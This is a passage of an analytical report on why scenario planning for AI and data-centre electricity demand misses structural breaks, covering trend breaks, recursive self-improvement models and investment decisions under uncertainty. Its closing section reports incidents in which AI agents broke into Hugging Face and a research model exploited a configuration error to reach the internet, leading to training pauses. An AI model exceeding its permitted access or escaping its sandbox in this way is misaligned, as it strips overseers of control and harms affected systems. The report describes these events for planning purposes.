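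This is a trend break without a jump. At seven extra points a year, the index would have been about 12 points above the old trend line by December 2025. That gap equals a year and a half of progress at the old rate, but it built up over 20 months, and no single model was close to ten years ahead of the old trend.

Epoch AI's analysis used data up to December 2025, so it reported the break at least 20 months after the break's estimated date. Nobody could have found the break in the index during 2024, because Epoch AI introduced the index in autumn 2025 and calculated the earlier scores retroactively. Even with the index, the break would have been hard to see at first. Six months later, the old and new trend lines were only about 3.5 points apart, and the best score rises in uneven steps as companies release new models.

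Another measure showed a possible change sooner. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, published in March 2025, found that the length of task AI could complete had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, and that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. The evidence for acceleration came from only a few models, but a planner could have used it to review their assumptions 11 months after the break.

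The date is approximate. A popular explanation for the break is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but OpenAI released the first well-known one in September 2024, five months after the estimated date. Either that date is slightly early or something else had already sped up progress.

The index did not exist when the scenarios were published, so none of them made claims about it. Aschenbrenner's essays, written two months after the break, extended the earlier pace of improvement and assumed that AI would speed up research only later. *AI 2027* described accelerating progress, but it appeared a year after the break and put most of the acceleration in 2026 and 2027. The faster rate has lasted so far, and Epoch AI put it at 14 points a year using data up to September 2026.

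### The DeepSeek sell-off

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's best public model on many tests and was much cheaper to use. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $5.6 million on the final training run of the model R1 was built on. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and it lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Shares in American power producers fell too, Constellation Energy's by about 21%.

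Investors seemed to expect a structural discontinuity. If companies could build good AI with far fewer chips, more AI would no longer mean more data centres, and many planned sites and power plants would have no customers.

But within ten days, in the first week of February, Alphabet said it would spend about $75 billion on capital projects in 2025 and Amazon about $100 billion, both well above the year before. The largest technology companies went on to spend over $400 billion that year, according to the IEA's figures near the start of this report. Nvidia's share price reached a new record in June.

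The sell-off was a surprise, but it did not change the trend in spending on chips and data centres. Nobody can check whether spending would have grown even faster without DeepSeek, but the lasting fall in demand that investors had priced in did not happen.

The model was less of a departure than the share price suggested. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued that month that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with how fast AI was already getting cheaper. As a competitor he had an interest in saying so, but the figures support his claim. The $5.6 million excluded research, staff, failed experiments and the price of the chips, so it was a mistake to compare it with another company's entire budget.

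Scenarios published around that time allowed for cheaper AI. Investors who sold on 27 January were in effect betting on an extreme version of the IEA's High Efficiency Case, which was published that April. They were also ignoring the Jevons paradox, since companies that can get more from each chip have a reason to buy more chips.

The sell-off could have misled a planner who used share prices as an indicator. A rule to review the plan after a 15% fall in Nvidia's shares would have triggered a review the same day, which would have done little harm. But a planner who responded by giving up a place in the queue for gas turbines would have had to rejoin a longer one. Waiting ten days for the February spending plans would have avoided the mistake, and the companies' first-quarter accounts, published in April and May, confirmed that they were spending the money.

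## Why a set of scenarios cannot foresee a break in its own structure

The experts behind the 2001 chip roadmap knew as much about transistors as anybody, and they still projected clock rates that never arrived. Perhaps they just made a mistake. But there is also an argument that perfectly competent planners would run into the same trouble, because no set of scenarios can foresee a break in its own structure:

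1. Planners build a set of scenarios from variables they have chosen, relations between those variables, and ranges for their values.
2. The set therefore contains only futures that those choices allow.
3. A structural discontinuity changes which variables matter or how they relate to each other.
4. So no scenario in the set describes the world after such a break. The authors may discover that the set has failed, but they can't work out from it what comes next.

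In the running example, data-centre electricity use is server capacity multiplied by the share of rated power drawn, the overhead and the hours in a year. A planner can vary these factors to reach any total from almost nothing to thousands of terawatt-hours. But no combination describes a world in which most AI work runs on phones, because none of the factors represents work done outside data centres.

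### How much is true by definition

Much of the argument is true by definition, because whether a change counts as a structural discontinuity depends on the model. If the planner adds a variable for AI work done on phones, a move to phones becomes an ordinary change in that variable, and a scenario can include it.

The statement that a set of scenarios cannot foresee a break in its own structure is true by definition. To make it a claim about the world, we must also claim that planners can't solve the problem by adding variables until nothing important is missing, and that the data they collect won't show them in time what is missing. Either of these claims could be false, so both need support from outside the definition.

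Step 2 is also weaker for stories than for equations. A spreadsheet can only calculate values for the variables it contains, but a writer can add any event, provided they think of it. One of CFG's stories, for example, includes an invasion of Taiwan, which was outside its nine conditions.

### Predicting what people will know

Karl Popper's *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) gives a reason why planners can't just add whatever is missing from their scenarios. He argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and that nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, so nobody can predict the course of history. If a planner could work out today what scientists will discover in 2029, the discovery would already exist. Popper thought the same limit applied to a calculating machine used to predict its own future results.

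The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with a Stone Age man who predicts that someone will invent the wheel within ten years. When a listener asks what a wheel is, the man has to describe one, and in doing so he invents it.

AI has a similar case. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The Berkeley researchers who projected flat electricity use in 2016 couldn't have described the transformer without inventing it. But a scenario in which somebody finds a profitable use for far more computation would have been enough for a utility to act on. So Popper's argument rules out predicting the content of a discovery, but it is a much weaker argument against imagining the effects.

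Popper accepted predictions of what will happen under stated conditions, which covers much of what scenario writers do. Many breaks also require no new knowledge. The 1973 oil embargo, for example, didn't depend on a discovery.

### The probability of "none of these"

Planners can admit that their list may be incomplete by giving some probability to the catch-all, the hypothesis that none of the listed scenarios is right. The trouble starts when evidence arrives. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of the catch-all, C, after a result E:

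> P(C | E) = P(C) × P(E | C) ÷ P(E)

P(E) is the chance of the result averaged over all the hypotheses, including the catch-all, C. To calculate it, the planner needs P(E | C), the chance of the result if none of the scenarios is right. The philosopher Abner Shimony pointed out in 1970 that the catch-all isn't a definite hypothesis, so it doesn't imply a value for P(E | C).

Suppose a planner gives 60% to the path that reaches 950 TWh in 2030, 30% to the slower path that reaches 700 TWh, and 10% to the catch-all. The IEA then publishes a 2027 figure of 450 TWh. With the 10% measurement error assumed earlier, a figure that low or lower has a 1.3% chance on the slower path and a 0.03% chance on the faster one. The planner has to guess the chance if neither path is right:

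| Guess for P(E given C) | Probability of the catch-all afterwards |
|---|---|
| 1% | 20% |
| 5% | 55% |
| 20% | 83% |

The planner can still compare the two listed paths, and the slower one is now about 23 times as likely as the faster one. But the planner's estimate of the chance that both are wrong depends almost entirely on the guess.

If someone later suggests a specific new scenario, the planner has to give it a probability. One way is to take that probability from the catch-all, a method the philosopher John Earman calls "shaving off" in *Bayes or Bust?* (1992). He objects that each new scenario then starts with a lower probability than the one before. If every new scenario takes half of what remains of a 10% catch-all, the fourth starts at about 0.6%, however plausible it is.

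The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that when people become aware of a new possibility, the ratios between the probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. If the faster path was twice as likely as the slower one and the new scenario gets 20%, the old two get 53% and 27%. The philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue that this can't be a general rule. For example, a planner might have favoured the faster path because rising memory prices suggested strong demand. When the planner realises that buyers could be hoarding chips, those prices become weaker evidence for the faster path, and the old ratio should change.

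A planner can still estimate how often scenario sets fail by looking at past ones, although that record is thin. The record could suggest a probability for the catch-all, but it wouldn't show which events the catch-all contains.

### Relations that change when people use them

A relation can also break because somebody acts on it. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic models built on past behaviour are unreliable guides to new policies, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. In the best-known case, unemployment had tended to be lower when inflation was higher, so it seemed that governments could reduce unemployment by accepting some inflation. But once workers and firms expected inflation, they allowed for it in wages and prices, and in the 1970s many countries had high inflation and high unemployment together.

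Suppose data centres have used 1% less electricity when its price rose by 10%. Operators may have barely reacted because they expected prices to fall again. A government that used this ratio to plan a permanent 10% tax would expect demand to fall by 1%, but it could fall further if companies built their next sites abroad. The past data covered only responses to temporary price rises.

Scenarios written for policymakers are especially prone to this problem because they are meant to change policy. But Lucas did not think the changes were unpredictable. He wanted economists to model people's aims and expectations, which should hold up better than the ratios when policy changes. His critique supports the claim that relations break, but leaves open whether a better model could predict how they break.

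### What the data look like before a ceiling

Planners might hope to notice a coming break in the data. A quantity that grows towards a ceiling often follows a logistic curve, which starts out almost exactly like an exponential one. If E is the value on the exponential curve and K is the ceiling, and growth started far below the ceiling, then approximately:

> logistic value = E ÷ (1 + E/K)

With yearly doubling, the two curves compare as follows, counting from the year in which the exponential reaches 10% of the ceiling:

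| Year | Exponential (% of ceiling) | Logistic (% of ceiling) | Logistic is lower by | Logistic growth in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 9.1 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 | 20 | 16.7 | 17% | 83% |
| 2 | 40 | 28.6 | 29% | 71% |
| 3 | 80 | 44.4 | 44% | 56% |

In year 0, when the exponential reaches a tenth of the ceiling, the curves are 9% apart, which is less than the 10% measurement error in the running example. The logistic's slower growth of 91% suggests a ceiling, but the same error in each reading makes that figure uncertain by about 27 percentage points. The exponential reaches half the ceiling 2.3 years later. By then the logistic is 33% lower, and a gas turbine ordered in year 0 would still not have arrived.

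The time available to notice a ceiling depends on how fast the quantity grows. At the running example's 14.4% a year, growing from a tenth of the ceiling to half of it takes 12 years, which is plenty. For training compute growing four- to fivefold a year, it takes about 13 months.

This example also shows that whether a change counts as a break depends on the model. The slowdown breaks the model of a planner who expected exponential growth, but a planner who knew about the ceiling would have used the logistic curve from the start and seen no break. The early data fit both curves almost equally well, so the second planner must have learned about the ceiling some other way.

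### Breaks that theory foresaw

People do sometimes learn about such things from theory. In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a chain reaction could release enormous energy. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He didn't know which element would work, and nobody discovered that uranium atoms split until December 1938. H. G. Wells had already described cities destroyed by atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which Szilard had read.

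Szilard foresaw the mechanism of a very large break five years before scientists found the material for it. MacIntyre could fairly reply that Szilard had already invented the chain reaction, so he was no longer predicting an invention. But what matters to a planner is that one person could describe the break well before it happened.

The failure of the clock-rate projections was similarly foreseeable. Robert Dennard and colleagues' 1974 paper, which set out the relation behind rising clock rates, also noted that one property of transistors doesn't shrink with their size, so anyone relying on the relation in 2001 could have read about its weak point there. At room temperature, a transistor of any size needs at least about 60 millivolts to cut its leakage current tenfold. Engineers therefore couldn't keep lowering the voltage forever without letting the chips leak.

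These cases show that people can foresee some structural breaks. But the theory of transistors only implied that clock rates would stop rising as they had. It didn't imply that manufacturers would respond by putting several cores on each chip, or that this kind of parallel computing would become the basis of AI. Szilard's theory didn't predict when the break would come.

### Models that include the break

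A planner can also build a model that switches between states, as the economist James Hamilton did for the American economy in 1989 with his regime-switching model. In one state, output grows by about 1.2% a quarter, and in the other it shrinks by about 0.4%. When the economy is growing, it has roughly a 10% chance each quarter of switching to the shrinking state. When it is shrinking, it has roughly a 25% chance of switching back, so a recession lasts about four quarters on average.

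For data centres, the two states could be the 3% annual growth of 2005 to 2015 and the 14.4% of the running example. If fast growth has a 10% chance of ending each year, it has a 41% chance of ending at least once by 2030. A planner using this model wouldn't be surprised by a return to slow growth, and could work out how much to spend preparing for it.

This is an improvement, and it answers the argument for every state on the list, but the model can only switch between states that somebody has described. The planner could add a third state in which AI work moves to phones, but would have to invent its growth rate and the chance of entering it, because there are no past cases to estimate them from.

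### Early-warning signals

Some systems behave differently before they break, even when nobody knows what is about to happen. In 2009 Marten Scheffer and colleagues reviewed evidence that lakes, climates and other systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach certain tipping points. If a fraction *ρ* of a disturbance is still there at the next reading, and new random disturbances keep arriving, the readings vary by:

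> variance = (variance of the new disturbances) ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When *ρ* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance roughly quadruples, and a disturbance takes nearly seven readings to fade by half instead of one. An observer can watch for both changes without a full model of the system. Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested this by slowly adding largemouth bass to a lake in Michigan. They found warning signals more than a year before the lake's food web finished changing.

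A sudden outside shock, such as an embargo, may come without any warning signal. Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings showed in 2012 that researchers who study only records that ended in collapse will find too many apparent warnings, because random drift sometimes looks like a warning.

Estimating *ρ* takes at least dozens of readings, and the IEA's annual figures will provide only four before the end of 2030. Hourly data from a power grid would be more suitable and could warn an operator that the grid was becoming unstable. Even a good signal shows only that something is changing. The researchers in the bass experiment could plan around a known outcome because they had chosen the fish.

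### AI that automates AI research

Several sets of scenarios already include the break that AI forecasters discuss most, the automation of AI research. Companies now use AI systems for part of the work of building better ones. If AI did all of it, each generation could help build the next, and the number of human researchers would no longer limit progress. *AI 2027* describes this in detail, and CFG made faster AI research one of its nine conditions.

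The technology publisher O'Reilly also includes something close to such a break in a pair of scenarios called economic singularity and normal technology. It warns that in the singularity scenario, most frameworks for thinking about technology adoption would be wrong or inadequate, and it doubts whether these two scenarios are the right choice. The writers can therefore name the break without knowing what the world after it would be like. In an Epoch AI podcast recorded in 2025, two researchers extended current trends and expected dramatic changes in the 2030s, but one of them said that the forecasting fails by 2040.

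A scenario can leave a lot open even when it includes the break. A planner who adds "AI automates AI research" to the running example still has to guess whether electricity use would rise or fall. Automated research might produce algorithms that do the same work with far fewer chips, so a given service would use less electricity. Or automated researchers might become so valuable that companies run them on every chip they can get. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarises an argument by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this could make computing ten or more times as expensive, until robots take over much of the chip supply chain. In either case, electricity use might barely change until new memory factories opened.

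### The 2026 dispute

Some of the disagreement over automated research is about what "recursive self-improvement" means. METR (2026) points out that some people use the term for any feedback from better AI to faster AI research, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or needs no people. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement "is starting to happen across the industry". According to METR, two of his colleagues had used the term for fully autonomous growth, the subject of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). Amodei could be right that feedback has started even if fully autonomous growth is still far away.

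Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid the term and ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in computing or human labour. Their answer depends on a product of three factors, which has to exceed 1:

> strength of the loop = return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of algorithmic progress

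The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In the estimate they use, both triple each year, so the return is 1. The Epoch Capabilities Index from the previous section rises by about 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold. This figure looks reasonable. If better algorithms and more computing count equally, tripling algorithmic efficiency and multiplying computing by 4.5 each year should add about 17 points a year, and the index has recently gained about 15.

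With these values, the loop can sustain itself only if each extra index point makes research at least 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. Claude had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit was not clearly above zero, so a fourfold gain is about 9% a point. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough to sustain itself.

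*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on 28 September 2026 by GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, looks at what happens once AI does all the research. Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it with others, including senior figures at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They argue that automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the thousands now working on the most advanced AI. According to 董's Chinese report on the paper, *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, it cites returns to research of about 1.2 to 1.9, based on historical data from three areas of AI research. If AI did all the research and returns stayed that high, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

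These two conclusions conflict less than they seem, because one concerns today's partly automated research and the other concerns full automation. If AI did all the work, doubling algorithmic efficiency would let a company run roughly twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. The other two factors would then multiply to 1, so only the return to research would matter. Cunningham and colleagues' value of 1 is exactly on the border, and the September paper's values are above it.

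The return to research also affects the verdict on the present. Combining the two papers' estimates gives these strengths for the loop:

| Claimed gain in researchers' productivity | Return of 1 | Return of 1.2 | Return of 1.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| Fourfold | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.07 |

Only one combination is above 1, and it relies on the fourfold figure that Cunningham and colleagues distrust. But they also list an estimate that algorithmic efficiency, counted across the whole development process, grows tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return would be 2.1, and the same fourfold gain would give 1.18. Published numbers can therefore support either conclusion. Cunningham and one of his co-authors say in their note for METR, where both work, that they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

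A larger problem is that the calculation assumes steady growth. Dividing the two growth rates gives the return to research only while algorithmic progress is roughly constant, and Cunningham and colleagues don't expect that to hold if AI starts accelerating its own development. The September paper's forecast also assumes that returns measured in the past would continue after full automation. Both groups model the break, but they have to estimate its strength from years when it had not happened.

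The acceleration might also stop early. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek report on the September paper, lists the reasons for doubt given in the paper itself: limited hardware, work that is hard to automate, and diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a company also has more computing power, so progress stops when the supply of chips stops growing. In another case, AI gets much better at tasks with answers that are easy to check, such as optimising code, but the wider economy hardly changes.

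### Whether anyone would see it happening

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks when the acceleration would become visible. He defines a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use for a disease:

> R = share of the gain that reaches the next system × gain in research productivity ÷ increase in difficulty

Suppose a small improvement in AI raises research productivity by 12%, half of that gain survives testing and gets used, and the next improvement is 5% harder to find. Then R is 0.12 × 0.5 ÷ 0.05, or 1.2. Each gain leads to a larger one in the next round of development when R is above 1, and the gains fade when it is below 1.

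Progress looks ordinary when R first passes 1. With R at 1.1, six months between generations, and invented but moderate values for the other parameters, a small lead doubles only every 11 years in Burtsev's formula. Conversely, a company that buys many more chips can progress very fast while R stays below 1. Observers therefore can't tell from a benchmark's slope which kind of growth is under way, although the RAND review of AI forecasting expresses hope for monitoring that detects discontinuities as well as extending trends.

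Measuring a single company may not work either. If two companies each have an R of 0.6 from their own improvements, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's, R for the pair is 1.2. Growth would be self-amplifying even though neither company's own figures showed it. Burtsev adds that R can drop below 1 again if research gets hard enough, so the acceleration might be temporary unless somebody finds a new approach.

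The indicators are suggestive but hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its AI research work with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1% five months earlier, but the company was measuring itself. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents stays around $150 to $165 into July and reaches roughly $600 by late August. He guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. Greater use of AI may or may not mean that researchers discover more. The Decoder reports that AI agents had made only small contributions on a METR task that involves speeding up the training of a small language model. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* concludes that existing evidence isn't enough to forecast how the automation of AI research will go.

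### Omissions the authors don't know about

The dispute over automated research counts against the strongest version of the argument, which is that scenarios cannot include a structural break at all. Planners can include a break once somebody has thought of it, and they can even calculate conditions under which it would happen. The serious difficulty is that they have no data from after the break, so they remain unsure about its size, timing and consequences.

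A set of scenarios can list only the omissions its authors know about. CFG, for example, listed several things it had left out on purpose. Neither the scenarios nor a catch-all probability will identify the omissions the authors don't know about. A failed test can alert them to the problem, but they would still have to find the missing variable somewhere else.

Other people may already know what a set of scenarios leaves out. A chip designer may be working on an accelerator that needs half as much memory, which would matter a great deal to a memory maker deciding whether to build a factory. In 1936, Szilard could have explained the nuclear chain reaction to an energy planner, who could not have derived it from a model of coal and oil.

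## Planning for breaks the scenarios do not contain

A planner who can't describe a coming break can still decide beforehand when to stop trusting the scenarios. Each condition in the earlier sections refutes one assumption or one path, so after an ordinary miss the planner can switch to another scenario in the set. After a structural discontinuity, switching would be a mistake because the other scenarios come from the same model.

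### Suspending the whole set

For the running example, a condition that covers every scenario might read:

> We will suspend all the scenarios if the latest IEA edition available on 31 December 2028 gives a 2027 figure below 450 or above 880 TWh. We will also suspend them if a reviewer who did not help write them judges that a cause missing from our list of assumptions explains more than half of the gap between any year's figure and the central path.

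The lowest path, which reaches 700 TWh in 2030, passes through 562 TWh in 2027, and the highest, which reaches 1,250 TWh in 2030, passes through 708 TWh. The limits are wider than this range because a 10% measurement error would often put a reading outside it even when true use was inside. With the wider limits, the chance of a false alarm is under 2% even if true use lies exactly on the lowest or highest path.

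Suspending the scenarios means basing no new commitments on them until somebody has rebuilt the model. The authors keep logging the readings, which they will need for the rebuild.

The limits on total electricity use miss mild breaks. If growth fell back to the 3% a year of 2005 to 2015, use would be about 515 TWh in 2027 and 562 TWh in 2030. A lower limit set the same way for 2030 would be 560 TWh, so a return to slow growth would never breach the limits. The growth rate is a better test because the slowest scenario grows by 7.6% a year. Two successive years of growth below 5% in the same IEA edition would be a good reason to suspend the scenarios.

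The clause about missing causes relies on a reviewer's judgement because nobody can set a threshold for a variable they haven't named. It also applies only when there is a gap to explain, so it would miss a structural discontinuity that left the total on its projected path.

### Reserving some probability

The planner can also set aside a probability for the catch-all. If the chance of a break in any one year (the hazard) is *h*, then:

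> chance of a break within T years = 1 − (1 − h)^T

The term (1 − h)^T is the chance of no break in *T* years. With a hazard of 3% a year, the chance of no break in five years is 0.97⁵, or 86%, so the chance of at least one is 14%.

Reserving 14% for a break widens the planner's ranges. Suppose that without a break, the planner gives a 15% chance to electricity use below 700 TWh in 2030 and 15% to use above 1,250 TWh. After a break, the planner can only guess, and gives each extreme 45%. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities raises each extreme from 15% to about 19%.

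There is very little evidence for the 3% figure. AI Impacts' survey of technological jumps gives about 0.1% a year for a single trend, but its data mostly cover features of individual products. Data-centre electricity use has had roughly one break in 20 years, when the slow growth after 2005 ended. With only one break in that period, the 90% confidence interval for the annual chance of a break runs from about 0.3% to 22%, or from 1% to 70% over five years.

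The formula also assumes a constant annual hazard, which is doubtful for a boom increasingly funded by debt. The planner should treat 3% as a stated guess that colleagues can challenge, though it is still better than reserving nothing.

### Finding out what is missing

Futurists call an event a wild card if it seems unlikely but would have very large effects. A planner in 2025 could easily have written a long list of wild cards and left out the helium shortage of 2026. Chip factories use helium for cooling, and Spencer and colleagues say that nothing can replace it in making advanced chips. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium until the conflict in the Middle East damaged its plants. Taiwan and South Korea, the main chip-making centres, had been buying more than half of their helium from the Gulf. Chip makers kept going by using their stocks and other suppliers.

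Another tool is the premortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein popularised in 2007. A team imagines that its plan has already failed, and each member writes down why. The memory maker's managers might imagine that it is 2031 and the new factory is half empty. The exercise lets people raise doubts without seeming disloyal. Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the technique in 2010 on students judging a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Students who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who criticised it in other ways.

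Lower confidence helps people who were overconfident, but it doesn't mean they can foresee more. Klein also cites a 1989 experiment as evidence that imagining an outcome has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying its causes. That experiment counted and classified the reasons people gave, but didn't check whether those reasons were correct.

*Future-Back Threat Modeling* (Vu, 2026), a preprint on computer security, suggests that analysts start from an imagined loss, list the beliefs that make it seem under control today, and design a test for each one. For the factory, one such belief would be that customers have to take the memory they reserved, which a lawyer could check in the contracts.

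Outside critics may know things the team doesn't. In 1986 David Schweiger and colleagues compared student groups that argued over a business case with groups that sought consensus. The groups that argued produced better recommendations, though their members enjoyed the work less. Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found in 2001 that someone who actually disagreed prompted more original thinking than someone playing devil's advocate. The memory maker would therefore do better to hire a chip designer who expects accelerators to need less memory than to ask a colleague who doesn't believe this to argue for it.

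In 1975 the management scholar Igor Ansoff proposed that companies act on weak signals, which are early and vague signs of a change. He reported that some managers who were surprised by the 1973 oil crisis had forecasts of it on their desks the day it happened. They had ignored the forecasts partly because they were waiting for information precise enough to plan with. Ansoff suggested matching the response to how much a company knows. A company that only senses something may go wrong can hold more cash or choose equipment with several uses, but it needs to know the nature of the threat before doing anything specific.

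The best evidence for this kind of watching comes from René Rohrbeck and Menes Kum. In 2018 they reported that large companies whose foresight practices matched their needs in 2008 were 33% more profitable than average seven years later. But well-run companies may be good at both foresight and making money, so the comparison doesn't show that foresight caused the higher profits.

The usual objection to all these tools is that they produce arbitrary lists. Nobody can say when a list is long enough, and people tend to add whatever was in the news that month. A planner can reduce the problem by listing effects instead of causes. A war, an earthquake or a helium shortage could each stop chip deliveries, and a company that can survive six months without deliveries doesn't need to guess which one will happen. Data centre failures have far more possible causes than effects, though the planner could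 still overlook an effect.

### Robust decision making and the 1 GW site

Planners can also look for decisions that depend less on foresight. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes at RAND, sets out a method for this called robust decision making. Analysts start with a proposed plan and simulate it in hundreds or thousands of futures, varying all the uncertain inputs at once. They use a computer to search for the conditions under which the plan does badly, then change the plan to cope with those conditions and run the simulations again. They often judge plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does in a given future than the best plan for that future.

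RAND researchers used the method with a water agency in Southern California. The agency's plan failed mainly when the climate became drier, less rain reached the groundwater, and climate change also reduced imported water. The agency could then compare specific additions to the plan, such as capturing more storm water, without first agreeing on a climate forecast.

A very small version of the calculation shows what waiting is worth. Suppose a 1 GW data centre costs $45 billion, the middle of Spencer and colleagues' range for AI sites. The finished site is worth $60 billion if demand holds and $15 billion if it breaks. Anything the company builds after learning the outcome costs 10% more. These are the profits in billions of dollars:

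| Plan | Demand holds | Demand breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Build everything now | 60 − 45 = 15 | 15 − 45 = −30 |
| Build half now, half later | 60 − 22.5 − 24.75 = 12.75 | 7.5 − 22.5 = −15 |
| Build everything later | 60 − 49.5 = 10.5 | 0 |

If demand breaks, the company never builds the part it postponed. Compared with building everything now, building half gives up $2.25 billion if demand holds and saves $15 billion if it breaks. With *p* as the chance of a break, half is better on average when:

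> 15 × p > 2.25 × (1 − p)

That is true when *p* is above about 13%. The hazard calculation gives 14%, just above that, and the average profits are $8.9 billion for half and $8.7 billion for everything. If the hazard were 2.8% a year instead of 3%, the two plans would be equally profitable on average. The evidence on hazards can't distinguish between those two rates, so the choice depends on what the calculation leaves out.

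The last row of the table shows that building everything later beats building half now at the same threshold of 13%, which complicates the case for building in stages. On these assumptions, the half-and-half plan always comes second, because the same choice is right for both halves. Judged by average profit, building in stages makes sense only if the early half brings something that waiting doesn't, such as customers, a grid connection or knowledge of actual demand.

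A planner who doesn't trust any probability can choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which favours building in stages. The largest regret is $30 billion for building everything now, $15 billion for building half and $4.5 billion for waiting. Building about 13% now and the rest later lowers the largest regret to $3.9 billion.

The example's biggest omission is the effect of delay. If arriving late costs the second half 10% of its value because rivals have taken customers, the threshold for building only half at first doubles to 26%. The loss could be much greater. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026), which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that some customers can cancel their leases if a data centre isn't ready on time. The example also assumes that the company will know whether demand has broken, although earlier sections showed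 that finding out can take years. However, a real break would probably make chips cheaper, so the second half might cost less than the first, which favours waiting.

Data-centre owners can pass some of this risk to their customers through long contracts. According to 張, in *AI放緩誰先遭殃？*, a Chinese article on a possible AI slowdown, the data-centre company CoreWeave has long contracts under which customers pay even for capacity they don't use. These contracts protect the owner well as long as the customers can pay. But the same article cites analysts at Bernstein who worry that 74% of the power CoreWeave has reserved for future sites is in rural areas. Those sites suit training, and may be harder to rent out if companies turn to live services that need to be close to users. A site near a city costs more but can also host those services.

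A hedge that reduces the loss from a break by $10 billion is worth at most $1.4 billion on average if the chance of a break is 14%. Writing down this limit helps because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out, people can defend almost any precaution by mentioning a catastrophe. That report favors spending that is useful in every scenario, such as funding people who can evaluate new AI systems.

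### Objections to causal scenarios

Theo Postma and Franz Liebl argued in *How to Improve Scenario Analysis as a Strategic Management Tool?* (2005) that the usual method removes surprises by design. Planners work out chains of causes and discard combinations that seem inconsistent, but trends often coexist with their opposites. A shopper may buy both the cheapest groceries and an expensive handbag. Postma and Liebl wanted planners to combine trends more freely and keep some scenarios that look contradictory.

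Planners who keep contradictions in their scenarios lose one of their few reasons for deleting any, and CFG's nine yes-or-no conditions alone allow 512 combinations. Many contradictions also disappear when the planner adds detail. For example, buying cheap groceries and expensive handbags is inconsistent only in a model with a single variable for how much people like to spend. An apparent contradiction may therefore be most useful as a hint that a variable is missing.

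James Derbyshire and George Wright argued in *Preparing for the Future* (2014) that planners who reason from causes to effects can only prepare for causes they have thought of. They proposed supplementing scenario planning with a second method, in which planners ask what would hurt or help an organisation, whatever the cause. The organisation can then limit its possible losses and keep cheap options that might pay off. The method draws on the writer Nassim Taleb's idea of antifragility, which means gaining from disorder.

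This is good advice for the 1 GW site, where $30 billion is at stake whether investors panic or a better chip appears. But planners can't ignore causes entirely. They have to know how a data centre earns money to see that losing customers would hurt it. They also need some idea of what is likely, since a company that protected itself against every possible loss would have no money left to build. Derbyshire and Wright themselves published a paper in 2017 on how scenario planners could analyse causes more fully.

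### The training pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, leading AI developers chose to stop training some of their own models, a possibility that infrastructure planners had hardly discussed. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. The company's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports a similar temporary halt at Anthropic.

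More pauses followed. In September an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Anthropic disclosed in its October filing for a stock-market listing that it had delayed a new base model by more than a month because it wanted better protection against theft first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). In December SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported another delay, of at least six weeks.

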